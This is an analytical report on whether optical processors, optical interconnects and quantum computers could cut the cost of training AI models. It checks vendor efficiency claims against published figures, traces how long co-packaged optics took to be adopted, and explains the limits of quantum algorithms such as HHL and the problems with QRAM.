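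The best case for optical hardware on speed comes from Opticore, a Berkeley company. Its processor uses the design Hamerly and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which inputs and weights both arrive as pulses of light. Hamerly's July 2026 conference abstract, *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, reports a 256 × 256 array that calculates with up to 7-bit precision at 20 billion samples per second. If every position in the array worked at that rate, its peak would be about 2,600 TOPS, more than half the B200's 8-bit speed.

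But the demonstration does not amount to a working 2,600-TOPS processor. In the original design, a full array would need 512 streams of numbers, one for each row and column, and the modulator chip that Opticore connected to it has 64 channels. The array would also need about 10 trillion input conversions per second. Based on Anderson and colleagues' figures for a 5-bit conversion and a read from on-chip memory, those inputs would draw about 127 watts, which gives about 21 TOPS per watt. If the converters' energy doubles with each extra bit, 7-bit inputs would draw about 430 watts, reducing the efficiency to 6 TOPS per watt. That is still slightly better than the B200, but the estimate leaves out the power used by the lasers, the outputs and off-chip memory.

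The table compares these systems with the B200. The speeds for PACE, the Microsoft machine, DUET and Opticore are calculated from matrix size and clock rate. A dash means the cited works give no comparable figure.

| System | Matrix size | Precision | Peak speed | Total power | Tasks and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (GPU) | Programmable | 8-bit or 16-bit | 4,500 or 2,250 TOPS | About 1,000 W | Trains and runs large models |
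| Lightmatter, 2025 | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit, shared exponents | 65.5 TOPS | 79.6 W | ResNet-18: 97.8% of digital accuracy |
| PACE, published 2025 | 64 × 64 | Binary inputs, 7.61-bit average | 2.7 TOPS | – | Ising problems |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | 0.026 TOPS | – | Simple images: 99.8% agreement with simulation |
| Photonic tensor processor, 2026 | 9 × 3 | – | – | – | CIFAR-10: 72.0% correct |
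| DUET, 2026 | Dot products of length 4 | – | 0.0000001 TOPS per cell | – | Image tasks and a Transformer |
| Opticore, 2026 | 256 × 256 | Up to 7-bit | 2,600 TOPS if fully driven | – | Matrix multiplication |

### Chips with very large claimed speeds

Two Chinese chips have much higher reported figures than any optical processor in the table. Tsinghua University says its 2024 Taichi chip performs 160 TOPS per watt and can sort images into about 1,000 categories. The university describes an efficiency gain of up to two orders of magnitude, but South China Morning Post's *Could China’s Taichi light-based chip show the way on AI?* reports that the researchers claim more than 1,000 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. The H100 performs about 2.8 TOPS per watt at peak 8-bit speed, so 160 TOPS per watt would make Taichi only about 57 times as efficient. The larger claim must therefore be based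 on something other than peak operations per watt.

*All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, describes LightGen, an image-generating chip with millions of photonic neurons that keeps information in the form of light between layers. *Chinese researchers develop optical AI chip outperforming Nvidia A100* (2025), an article on the technology site Techdatorom, lists a speed of 35,700 TOPS and an efficiency of 664 TOPS per watt, which implies a power of about 54 watts. On those numbers, LightGen would be eight times as fast as a B200 and nearly 150 times as efficient.

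Operations on an all-optical chip aren't necessarily the same as operations on a GPU, though. A digital computer might need millions of multiplications to simulate light spreading through a patterned material. A researcher can count all of those as the chip's operations, even if nobody can set the individual weights or use them to multiply two arbitrary matrices. Zhu and colleagues found that published figures for photonic chips differ by orders of magnitude, largely because researchers choose different tasks and precisions and don't consistently include lasers, converters and control circuits. LightGen may well be efficient at generating the images its designers chose, but its speed in TOPS is little help in estimating the cost of training a language model.

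### Checking a claim of 500 TOPS per watt

Microsoft projects that a larger version of its machine would reach 500 TOPS per watt, or 2 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation. Kalinin and colleagues assume 100 million weights, each performing one MAC two billion times per second, for a total of 400,000 TOPS. They estimate that the 25 modules holding the weights would together draw 800 watts. The projected efficiency is 111 times that of the latest GPUs, which they put at up to 4.5 TOPS per watt.

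The figure of 25 modules is optimistic because it assumes that each module could handle both positive and negative weights. The machine the same researchers built uses two separate panels for this. Without that capability, they estimate that 100 million weights would need 50 modules, which would halve the efficiency if each module used the same power.

The machine also repeats each calculation until the signal settles. At nine passes per answer, it does nine times as many operations as an ordinary network of the same size that makes one pass. If the ordinary network were just as accurate, eight of the nine passes would be wasted.

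Conversion adds little to the energy use, because the signal stays analog during all nine passes. By Anderson and colleagues' figures, converting 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs takes about 0.2 microjoules, compared with 7.2 microjoules for the passes. Memory adds more if the model is too big for the machine. Fetching and converting 100 million new weights takes about 1,800 microjoules, or 1.8 microjoules per answer if the machine loads new weights after every 1,000 answers.

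The table makes these corrections one after another.

| Correction | TOPS per watt | Advantage over the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| None (published projection) | 500 | 111 times |
| Separate modules for positive and negative weights | 250 | 56 times |
| Nine passes count as one | 28 | 6.2 times |
| Input and output conversion | 27 | 6.0 times |
| New weights after every 1,000 answers | 22 | 4.8 times |

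The correction for repeated passes has the largest effect and is the most debatable. Kalinin and colleagues argue that models of this type can reason better than ordinary ones of the same size. If a GPU also needed nine passes to do as well, the final advantage would be about 43-fold. Cooling would add a similar percentage to the energy use of both machines, so it would hardly change the comparison. The design uses light-emitting diodes, so there is no laser energy to add.

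All these figures depend on a speed that the existing machine doesn't reach. A trip round its loop takes 20 nanoseconds, 40 times as long as the half nanosecond used in the projection. If the larger machine were also 40 times slower than projected and drew the same power, even the 43-fold advantage would disappear. It would probably draw less power at the lower speed, though, so some advantage might remain.

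The efficiency of Lightmatter's existing processor depends heavily on which power is counted. Dividing its speed by the 1.6 watts of optical power alone would give 41 TOPS per watt, 50 times the figure for the whole package. Even the package figure may be too high. A laser that turned 10% of its electricity into light would need 16 watts to produce that optical power, and if the package's 78 watts of electrical power don't include this, the efficiency falls from 0.82 to 0.70 TOPS per watt. Lightmatter's server also has two ordinary processors for every eight optical ones, and the two ordinary processors can together draw several hundred watts.

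### What companies say they will sell

Lightmatter presents its optical processor as research for the future and says it currently focuses on connecting chips. Its timeline, *Building What Comes Next*, lists optical links as its production hardware for 2025.

Lightelligence has gone further towards selling a processor. Its *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) dates PACE to 2021 and says that the company launched a successor, Tianshu, in March 2025. Tianshu has a 128 × 128 matrix and fits into an ordinary server. Lightelligence says that Tianshu has run complex commercial models and has lower latency than GPUs in specific algorithms, which is a narrower claim than higher throughput or lower cost.

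The German company Q.ANT announced its second-generation processor, designed for standard servers, in November 2025. According to *Computing at the Speed of Light* (2026), a post on the personal blog The Milo Way, Q.ANT claims 30 times lower energy use and 50 times higher performance than GPUs. Another site, Live in the Future, describes the 50-fold gain as an improvement over Q.ANT's own first generation. If that is right, the new processor could still be slower than a GPU. Live in the Future also estimates that it reaches 17 to 34 TOPS per watt, but this assumes that the first generation was about as efficient as a GPU.

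The same site says that Lumai's Iris Nova processor runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and uses 90% less power than an equivalent GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model would be far larger than any that the *Nature* papers describe. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know how fast the system generates text and how much of its arithmetic is done with light. Live in the Future says that neither Lumai nor Q.ANT has disclosed a peak speed.

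The companies' own researchers made the measurements in the *Nature* papers. Lightelligence says the journal's reviewers praised the PACE paper for measuring a complete system instead of extrapolating from a small one. Measuring a complete system makes the data more useful, but peer reviewers don't normally test devices themselves. Nature Asia (2025) reports that both the PACE and Lightmatter teams think their systems can scale up but need further optimisation.

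We can't calculate these processors' cost per operation without their prices, but we can use their speed to estimate how cheap they would have to be. If a B200 cost $35,000, Lightmatter's processor would have to cost about $1,000 to match the B200's 16-bit price-performance at peak speed. For its price-performance to be 54 times better, which would count as a discontinuity at the recent rate of progress, it would have to cost about $19. That price is implausible for a package of six chips, so a sudden drop in the price of compute would require a much faster processor.

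### Are optical processors catching up?

Optical processors are improving quickly. PACE had 4,096 multipliers in 2021, and Lightmatter's package had 65,536 by 2025, a 16-fold increase. Opticore has since put the same number of positions in a single array and calculated at a much higher rate. The electronics in these systems could also improve. PACE uses a 28-nanometre manufacturing process and Lightmatter's control chips use a 12-nanometre one, both much less advanced than the processes used for leading GPUs. Since nearly all of the power in Lightmatter's package goes to electronics, better circuits could save a lot of energy, although converters tend to benefit less than digital logic from smaller transistors.

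Larger arrays would also improve efficiency. Dumé reports that Lightmatter's team thinks its design could grow to 512 × 512 on a single chip. A core of that size would have 16 times as many multipliers but only four times as many inputs and outputs, so it could be up to four times as efficient, or about 3.3 TOPS per watt. That would beat the B200's 16-bit efficiency. But Lightmatter controls every optical component individually, and the power this takes would grow with the number of multipliers. The components would also have to become much smaller. The existing 128 × 128 core covers about 350 square millimetres, and 16 times that area is more than six times what standard equipment can print in one exposure.

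GPUs are also improving. Lightmatter's 2025 processor has about the same 16-bit efficiency as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. An optical processor that cost as much as a GPU but started with 1/34 of its speed would take about 12 years to catch up if it doubled its performance per dollar every year and GPUs continued to improve by 49% a year. A design like Opticore's could shorten that considerably, but only if engineers can supply the whole array with data at full speed and keep the cost of the converters and memory down.

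## Where does light already reduce the cost of training, and how long did adoption take?

Light already carries data between the chips in large training clusters, but it does almost none of the arithmetic. Optical links have made bigger clusters practical and have probably cut the cost of training by about 10%. The latest type of link took at least six years to go from a demonstration to its first large installation.

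### Why training moves so much data

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many. They can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a share of the batch (data parallelism), split each large matrix between chips (tensor parallelism), or assign different layers to different chips (pipeline parallelism). Most large runs combine these methods. The copies must average their gradients before every update, while chips that split a matrix or hold successive layers exchange intermediate results throughout each step.

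Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 chips, arranged as 100 copies of 100 chips each. One set of 16-bit gradients takes 200 gigabytes. To average the gradients by the usual method, each copy sends nearly twice that amount, or about 4 gigabytes per chip, which takes 0.08 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. With a batch of 4 million tokens and chips that each do 400 trillion FLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 0.6 seconds. The exchange therefore lengthens each step by 13%, or less if it overlaps with the arithmetic. On 100,000 chips with the same batch, the exchange would still take 0.08 seconds, which is longer than the 0.06 seconds needed for the arithmetic.

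Moving data also uses a lot of energy. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of a typical optical module at 21 pJ per bit. At that rate, sending one 16-bit number takes about 340 pJ, as much as a B200 uses for roughly 380 multiply-accumulates at the same precision.

### Copper, optical modules and optical switches

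Copper cables are the cheapest way to connect chips, but electrical signals fade quickly at high data rates. At 800 gigabits per second, copper can't reliably link the servers in one rack to a switch at the end of the row, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia turns to silicon photonics to supercharge next-gen AI clusters*. Longer links use pluggable modules, which slot into the front of a switch or server and convert electrical signals to light.

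The signal loses about 22 decibels crossing the circuit board to a pluggable module. That leaves about 1/160 of its power, so the module needs extra circuits to restore it. Co-packaged optics puts the converter in the same package as the switch chip, which cuts the loss to about 4 decibels and leaves about 40% of the signal's power. Jacobs reports that the power each port uses falls from about 30 watts to 9.

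Placing the optics closer to the chip doesn't always save energy, though. In some co-packaged designs, the connections have to fan out over longer wires to make room for the optics, so the chip needs stronger transmitters. Bernadskiy and colleagues found that these designs use about as much energy as pluggable modules without a signal processor.

An optical circuit switch redirects light with tiny movable mirrors, without converting it to an electrical signal. It can connect any input fibre to any output fibre, but takes milliseconds to change the connection, whereas an ordinary network switch can send each packet of data to a different place.

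| Connection | Reach | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable | Mostly within a rack | No conversion to light | Lowest |
| Pluggable optical module | Between racks and rows | About 21 pJ per bit | Over 10 times copper, in Google's 2023 account of optical links |
| Co-packaged optics | Between racks and rows | About 6 pJ per bit, for 9 watts at 1.6 terabits per second | No public price |
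| Optical circuit switch | Joins optical links | Very little beyond that of the links | No more per port than an InfiniBand switch, according to Google |

The price gap between optical links and copper may narrow. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) identifies the signal processor as the most expensive part of a pluggable module and suggests that co-packaged links without this processor could become as cheap as copper at high volumes. *ACOS* (2026) concludes that arrays of small, cheap optical switches can compete with ordinary network switches on cost and performance if developers accept that not every chip can connect directly to every other chip.

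### Google's optical network

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from a working system. It describes a supercomputer that Google has used since 2020, with 4,096 chips divided into 64 blocks of 64, each filling one rack. Copper connects the chips within each block, and 48 optical circuit switches connect the blocks. The whole optical network, including modules and fibre, accounts for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

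Google originally chose optical switches for reliability and scale. Each of the 64 blocks of chips depends on 16 host computers. If each host works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 16 work about 85% of the time, so around 54 blocks are usable on average. The switches let a 1,024-chip job use any 16 working blocks, so there is room for three such jobs at once. With fixed wiring, the same job would need 256 particular hosts to be working, which would happen about 8% of the time.

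The switches also let users rearrange the network for each job. A search for better settings made one language model train 2.3 times as fast as it did with a novice's settings, and GPT-3's pre-training run 1.2 times as fast as it did with an expert's. But the search also changed how the model was split across the chips, so these gains aren't due to the optics alone.

Jouppi and colleagues used a simulator to compare their optical network with one based on InfiniBand, a common type of electronic switching. The InfiniBand version needed 568 switches and took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long to combine gradients. Communication takes up only part of the training time, so the overall slowdown might be as little as 10%. These are estimates by Google engineers for their own design, and nobody built the InfiniBand version. Language models trained on the optical system at about 60% of peak speed on average,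 but the chips and software also contributed to that speed.

### How much better links can save

A chip costs almost as much while it waits for data as while it calculates, so the cost of a useful operation is inversely proportional to utilisation. If better links raised utilisation from 35% to 45%, the cost would fall to

35 / 45 ≈ 78%

of its former level, a saving of 22%. If the links also added 5% to the total bill, the saving would be 18%. These percentages are only illustrative, because no public measurement shows that optical links alone have raised utilisation this much. The 10% difference in Google's simulation would reduce the cost by about 9%, equivalent to three months of progress at 49% a year.

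The best data on co-packaged optics come from the cloud company Lambda, which compared Nvidia's new switches with conventional ones. The new switches had 3.8% lower latency within a rack and 10.1% lower latency across a larger group of racks, but throughput was identical, which suggests little direct gain in utilisation. Fewer interruptions could still raise utilisation over a long training run. Nvidia claims up to 15 times higher reliability, but Lambda's announcement includes no failure counts.

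The power savings are modest for a whole data centre. A Lambda engineer quoted in ServerNews' *NVIDIA разработала CPO-коммутатор Quantum-X InfiniBand Photonics Q3450-LD со 144 портами 800G* says a co-packaged switch draws 3.95 kilowatts, 44% less than the 7.0 kilowatts of a comparable conventional one. He also says a site with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 optical modules at roughly 25 watts each. Together the modules would draw 16 megawatts, compared with 128 megawatts for GPUs of 1,000 watts each. If the modules' power fell by a factor of 3.5, as Nvidia originally claimed, the site would save at most 8% of the combined total. Energy is about 9% of the cost of a training run, so the run would become less than 1% cheaper. A site short of electricity could use the savings to run up to 9% more GPUs, though the power needed for cooling and other equipment would reduce that gain.

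Even perfect links couldn't deliver ten years' worth of progress at once. Raising utilisation from 35% to 100% would make useful operations 2.9 times cheaper. Cottier and colleagues estimate that networking makes up 17% of the cost of a training run. If it also became free, the total gain would be 3.4-fold, or about three years of progress. If utilisation started at 20%, the lowest figure in Epoch AI's range, the total gain would be sixfold, or four and a half years of progress.

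Optical links have helped to sustain the existing decline in the cost of training compute. Without faster links, chips in growing clusters would have been idle more of the time, and the cost of useful computation would have fallen more slowly than the price of chips. Epoch AI's main price-performance series doesn't include these links because it covers only accelerators. Optical links have had a larger effect on the size of training runs. Google's TPU v4 system was nearly ten times as fast as its predecessor, mainly because it had four times as many chips and each was about twice as fast.

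### Products in 2026

Nvidia is the furthest along with co-packaged optics for AI clusters. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reports that Nvidia moved its Spectrum-X Ethernet switches into full production in August 2026. Nvidia claims that the switches use a fifth of the power of conventional optics and run ten times as long between incidents, and it names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the first adopters. In November, Lambda announced a network of more than 10,000 GPUs that uses Nvidia's InfiniBand version, calling it the first large-scale deployment of co-packaged optics.

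These switches connect servers in different racks. The much denser traffic between accelerators that work as a single unit still travels mostly over copper, but several other companies are developing optical links for it.

Lightmatter's timeline lists optical links as production hardware for 2025, but its chief executive, Nick Harris, told 聯合新聞網 (*Lightmatter攜台廠OCP秀200Tbps交換器 CPO拚2029年大出貨*, 2026) that the company would start shipping its Passage L20 optical engine and Guide DR laser module in 2027. He expects its co-packaged products to reach higher volumes from late 2028. Harris estimates that using each fibre in both directions could save $1.6 billion in network construction for a one-gigawatt data centre, a few per cent of the tens of billions of dollars that such a site and its hardware cost.

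Ayar Labs is also still preparing for volume production. It has shown a server design with more than 100 terabits per second of optical bandwidth per accelerator (Ayar Labs, 2026). In December 2026, Ayar Labs and MediaTek (2026) announced that they had sent a set of finished chip designs for manufacture. Customers have not yet received the first chips for evaluation.

Marvell bought Celestial AI in early 2026 and expects the first revenue from Celestial's technology in the second half of fiscal 2028 (from around August 2027), with sales reaching an annual rate of $500 million by the end of that fiscal year. One planned product connects processors to a shared pool of memory in a separate box. It could ease the memory shortage, since buyers now have to buy more accelerators to get more high-bandwidth memory. But TechRadar's *32 TB RAM for your GPUs* reports that the product's chip did not yet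 exist in October 2026, that it is meant mainly for running language models rather than training them, and that Marvell has not published an estimate of the savings.

### From demonstration to volume use

In the table, the interval for co-packaged optics starts with Intel's demonstration of an optical engine for network switches. Research on placing optics beside chips began earlier, so counting from the first laboratory work would give a longer interval.

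| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Intel demonstrates an optical engine designed to sit beside a switch chip |
| March 2025 | Nvidia announces its InfiniBand and Ethernet switches |
| June 2026 | Lambda uses the InfiniBand switch in production |
| July 2026 | Nvidia and Broadcom are shipping small quantities |
| August 2026 | Nvidia announces full production of the Ethernet switch |
| November 2026 | Lambda announces a network of more than 10,000 GPUs |
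| 2027–2028 | Analysts expect volume shipments |

Adoption took about six years to reach a large installation and will probably take seven to nine to reach volume use. Even the last stage fell behind schedule. In March 2025, Nvidia expected the InfiniBand switch to be available that year, but the web page *Spectrum-X Photonics* dates Lambda's production use, one of the first by a cloud company, to June 2026.

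Manufacturing yield was one of the main obstacles. A package works only if all its parts do, so small losses multiply (Yi and Wilkerson, 2026, *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*). If a package has 20 parts and each has a 99% chance of working after assembly, only 82% of packages will work. Nvidia reduced this problem by designing optical engines that it can test before assembly and fibre connectors that attach at the final stage.

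Heat also makes the design harder. It shifts the wavelength of lasers and lowers their efficiency, and some optical parts respond to changes of only a few degrees. Nvidia therefore keeps the lasers outside the package, in modules that a technician can replace. Its InfiniBand switch has 18 of these modules for 144 ports. Its newer design needs two lasers per 1.6 terabits per second instead of eight, so there are fewer lasers to fail.

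Packaging capacity still limits the supply of switches with co-packaged optics. The research firm TrendForce expects volume shipments in 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*. TrendForce says that few suppliers can make optical engines reliably, and that the switches compete with AI chips for the same advanced packaging. Harris thinks the main shortages are lasers and fibre.

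Buyers had good reasons to delay adopting co-packaged optics. Optical modules are among the parts that data centres replace most often, and technicians can swap pluggable ones without disturbing the switch. Yi and Wilkerson warn that a fault in co-packaged optics could mean replacing the whole package. They also argue that a lack of common standards makes each design a custom product and slows adoption. They add that buyers can no longer upgrade the optics separately from the chips. Pluggable modules also kept improving and remained a safe alternative.

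### What this means for optical processors

Optical processors can use some of the same factories, lasers and packaging methods as optical links, so progress with links should help them. But a link only has to deliver the same bits as the cable it replaces, and its receiver can correct small errors, so AI developers don't have to change their models or much of their software. In an analog optical processor, errors become part of the calculation, and buyers would also need compilers, number formats and training methods suited to noisy hardware.

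Six to nine years is therefore more likely to be a minimum for optical processors than a typical time. Counted from 2025, when Lightmatter published its processor, that range would put large-scale use between 2031 and 2034. Starting the count in 2025 is optimistic, because the processor is still far slower than a GPU.

A company that designs its own chips, network and software could move faster, since it wouldn't have to wait for industry standards or persuade outside buyers. Google, which was in this position, began using its optical switches in the TPU v4 system in 2020 but published its detailed account only in 2023. Outsiders might also hear about a successful optical processor years after its first use.

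## Which parts of training could a quantum computer speed up?

No known quantum algorithm speeds up the whole training of a large language model. Researchers have proposed faster quantum methods for parts of the work, such as searching, averaging and solving linear equations, and for the later training of networks after most of their weights have been removed. The largest speedups depend on the data already being in quantum form and on nobody needing to read out the full result, and neither condition holds when a developer trains a language model.

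### Amplitudes and interference

The state of *n* qubits is described by 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible string of *n* 0s and 1s. An amplitude can be negative or complex, and its squared size is the probability that measuring the qubits gives that string. A measurement gives a single string and destroys the rest of the state.

Negative amplitudes allow possibilities to cancel. Suppose a qubit starts as 0 and passes through a Hadamard gate, which gives 0 and 1 an amplitude of about 0.71 each. Measuring it now would give each result half the time. If the qubit instead goes through the same gate again, there are two routes to each result. The routes to 0 contribute 0.5 each and add up to 1. The routes to 1 contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The qubit is therefore certain to be 0, whereas a coin tossed a second time would still be random. This adding and cancelling of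 amplitudes is called interference.

A quantum computer can hold a million candidate answers in one state and check them all in one pass, but measuring the state then returns a random candidate, which is no better than guessing. A useful algorithm also needs steps that make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel. How well this works depends on the structure of the problem, so the speedup varies enormously between problems.

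| Speedup | Quantum steps if a classical computer needs 10¹² | If it needs 10²⁴ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (square root) | 1 million | 10¹² | Searching an unsorted list |
| Quartic (fourth root) | 1,000 | 1 million | Some linear algebra, against the best known classical method |
| Exponential (logarithm) | About 40 | About 80 | Linear equations that meet strict conditions |

These counts leave out constant factors and the time each step takes. A quantum speedup over the best known classical method can also shrink when someone finds a faster classical one.

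### Search and averaging

Grover's algorithm finds one marked item among *N* in about 0.79 × √*N* steps. Each step flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which increases the marked item's amplitude by about 2/√*N*. For a million items, the algorithm takes about 785 checks, while a classical computer takes 500,000 on average.

Grover's algorithm is poorly suited to training. Even a tiny model with 200 one-bit weights has about 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of weight values, and the algorithm would need 10³⁰ checks to find the best one. Gradient descent doesn't search through these combinations, because it uses the gradient to determine which way to move every weight. A developer could in principle use Grover's algorithm to choose the best of 10,000 combinations of training settings in about 79 checks. But the algorithm has to do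 each check on a superposition, so each check would require a complete training run on the quantum computer.

A related method, amplitude estimation, speeds up averaging. To estimate an average to within 0.1% of the range, a classical computer needs about a million random samples and a quantum computer needs on the order of a thousand steps. Training involves averages, since the gradient for a batch is the mean of the gradients for its tokens, but this mean has one entry for every weight. *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Multivariate Mean Estimation* (Arjan Cornelissen, Yassine Hamoudi and Sofiene Jerbi, 2022) cites a proof that the quantum advantage disappears when there are fewer samples than entries. Training a model with 100 billion weights on batches of 4 million tokens involves far fewer samples than entries.

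### Solving linear equations

The best-known exponential speedup relevant to machine learning comes from the HHL algorithm, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves a system of linear equations *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known *n* × *n* matrix, *b* is a known list of *n* numbers and *x* is the unknown list. Fitting a straight-line model to data is a problem of this type, because the best weights *w* satisfy *X*ᵀ*Xw* = *X*ᵀ*y*, where *X* holds the examples and *y* the correct answers.

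The algorithm uses the fact that a symmetric matrix only stretches or shrinks certain vectors, called its eigenvectors. It works in four steps:

1. Encode *b* in the amplitudes of about log₂ *n* qubits. This state is automatically a combination of the eigenvectors of *A*.
2. Use a routine called phase estimation to record, next to each eigenvector, the factor *λ* by which *A* stretches it.
3. Multiply each part of the state by a number proportional to 1/*λ*, which undoes the stretching. This step succeeds only some of the time, so the algorithm has to repeat or amplify it.
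4. Erase the record of *λ*. The amplitudes are now proportional to the entries of *x*.

The number of steps in the original version grows as

log(*n*) × *s*² × *κ*² / *ε*

where *s* is the number of nonzero entries in each row, *ε* is the allowed error and *κ*, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest *λ* to the smallest. A standard classical method takes roughly *n* × *s* × √*κ* steps. If *n* is a trillion, *s* is 10, *κ* is 1,000 and *ε* is 0.01, the quantum algorithm takes about 4 × 10¹¹ steps and the classical one about 3 × 10¹⁴. The gain is about 800-fold, far less than the logarithm alone would suggest. Later quantum algorithms depend much less on *κ* and *ε*, so they would do better here.

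In his 2015 essay *Read the fine print*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed four conditions that a problem must meet to benefit from HHL. The table compares them with training a language model.

| Condition | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| The computer can load *b* into amplitudes quickly | Text follows no simple formula, so a computer has to read it piece by piece |
| The computer can apply *A* efficiently as a quantum operation, for example because most entries are zero | The weight matrices are usually dense, and the network is nonlinear, so no single matrix describes it |
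| *κ* is small | The curvature of a network's error typically has many values near zero, which makes *κ* huge |
| The user needs only a few facts about *x* | The developer needs all the weights |

Even advocates of quantum machine learning accept the main caveats. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) lists an exponential speedup for the HHL algorithm, but also notes the overhead of loading data and reading out results, and the algorithm's sensitivity to the matrix.

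### Getting the data in

Reading the training data can take longer than the quantum calculation. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At one token per microsecond, reading them once takes 15 million seconds, or about 174 days. A GPU cluster avoids this delay by splitting the text among thousands of chips. A quantum computer could also load several streams at once, but it would need more qubits. It may also have to load the data many times, because measurement destroys the quantum state that holds the data and an unknown state cannot be copied. Loading the data ten times at one token per microsecond would take almost five years.

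Many proposals avoid this problem by assuming quantum random-access memory (QRAM). Unlike ordinary memory, which looks up one address at a time, QRAM takes a superposition of addresses and returns a superposition in which each address is paired with the number stored there. According to *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021), querying a memory of *N* items takes only about log *N* steps, but the memory needs about *N* additional qubits.

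The most thorough critique is Jaques and Rattew's *QRAM* (2023). Ordinary memory can send a signal to one location without involving the others. If an address is in a superposition of all locations, every location has to take part in the query. In what they call active QRAM, a classical controller has to apply a laser pulse or other operation to each part of the memory, so each query takes a number of operations proportional to *N*.

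These operations can happen in parallel, but then the machine needs about as many control processors as memory cells, and those processors could do the calculation themselves. Jaques and Rattew show this for a broad class of matrix problems that includes the one HHL solves. To apply a polynomial of degree *k* to a matrix, any general quantum algorithm needs at least about *k* QRAM queries, while a classical computer needs about *k* matrix-vector multiplications. When the control processors share the work, each multiplication takes about as long as one QRAM query, so the quantum advantage disappears. They found one exception, for machines too large for their processors to share a memory but small enough for signal delays not to matter, and they regard it as the least realistic case.

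Passive QRAM would answer a query without outside control, so this argument would not apply. But such a memory can't correct errors as it runs, so each part may need an error rate of around 1/*N* or less. Jaques and Rattew found no existing proposal that avoided both active control and unrealistically low error rates. They have not proved that cheap QRAM is impossible, and they accept that their objections may be possible to overcome up to about 2³⁰ bits. That is enough for about 63 million tokens at 17 bits each. A memory for 15 trillion tokens would have to be about 240,000 times larger.

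### Getting the weights out

A result stored in amplitudes takes many runs to read. The amplitudes of 37 qubits could represent 100 billion weights, but a theorem called Holevo's bound limits what anyone can read from those qubits to 37 bits per run. At 16 bits per weight, the weights contain 1.6 trillion bits, so reading them all would take at least 43 billion runs. Each run has to repeat the whole calculation, including any loading. Practical methods need even more runs, partly because an ordinary measurement shows the size of an amplitude but not its sign.

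Some tasks don't require the full result of a quantum computation. A bank estimating its total risk, for example, needs only one number. But a developer who trains a language model on a quantum computer and wants to run it on ordinary chips needs all the weights.

### Classical algorithms that caught up

In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, which predict what customers will like from a table of past choices. Its running time grew with the logarithm of the table's size, and no known classical algorithm came close. In 2018, Ewin Tang showed that the claimed exponential speedup came largely from the way the algorithm received its data.

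As Jaques and Rattew explain, the quantum algorithm assumes that the table is already stored in a special data structure, and building that structure takes at least one step per nonzero entry. With similar preparation, a classical computer can build a structure that lets it pick entries at random, with probability proportional to their squares. Measuring the quantum state would produce the same kind of sample. Recommendation tables are close to low-rank, meaning a few underlying patterns account for most of their entries, so a modest sample is enough to approximate the whole table. Tang's algorithm therefore also runs in time that depends on the logarithm of the table's size.

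Researchers have since extended this approach, known as dequantization, to other quantum machine-learning algorithms. It usually requires a low-rank matrix, or a sparse matrix and a simple calculation. Some quantum advantage may survive. For a polynomial of degree *k*, a quantum algorithm needs about *k* queries, while leading classical methods of this type take about *k*⁹ steps. With *k* = 10, that is about ten queries against about a billion steps. But this comparison assumes that QRAM queries need few resources. If each query needs active control of the whole memory, the remaining advantage disappears.

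### Gradient descent on a pruned network

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a quantum version of gradient descent for training large neural networks. For a network with *n* weights and *T* training steps, the algorithm's running time grows as *T* or *T*², depending on the conditions, multiplied by a power of log *n*. Ordinary gradient descent takes time proportional to *T* × *n*.

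HHL only handles linear equations, but the gradient of a neural network changes with the weights in a nonlinear way. The algorithm gets around this with a technique called Carleman linearization. Suppose a single weight *u* changes at each step by *au* + *bu*². If *u*² is treated as a separate variable *v*, the change is *au* + *bv*, which is linear. The rule for updating *v* then involves *u*³ and *u*⁴, which need variables of their own, and so on without end. The algorithm keeps the first few powers and drops the rest. For 100 billion weights, a list of all the products of three weights has 10³³ entries. No classical computer could store that many, but about 110 qubits could hold them as amplitudes.

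The method works only if training is dissipative, which roughly means that small errors shrink from one step to the next. Otherwise the error from the dropped terms grows exponentially. The network must also be sparse, with most weights zero, so that the quantum computer can load the weights and read them out quickly. Liu and colleagues therefore propose pre-training the network on ordinary hardware, deleting most of its weights and using the quantum computer only for the next phase of training.

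They tested these conditions by simulation on ResNets, a type of image-recognition network. After pre-training one with 7 million weights, they pruned all but the largest 10%. Their estimate of the error fell at first and then began to grow exponentially, so they proposed downloading and reloading the weights every 100 steps. For a network with 103 million weights, they calculated only the curvature of its error just after pruning, which suggested similar behaviour. They did not run the quantum algorithm or test a language model.

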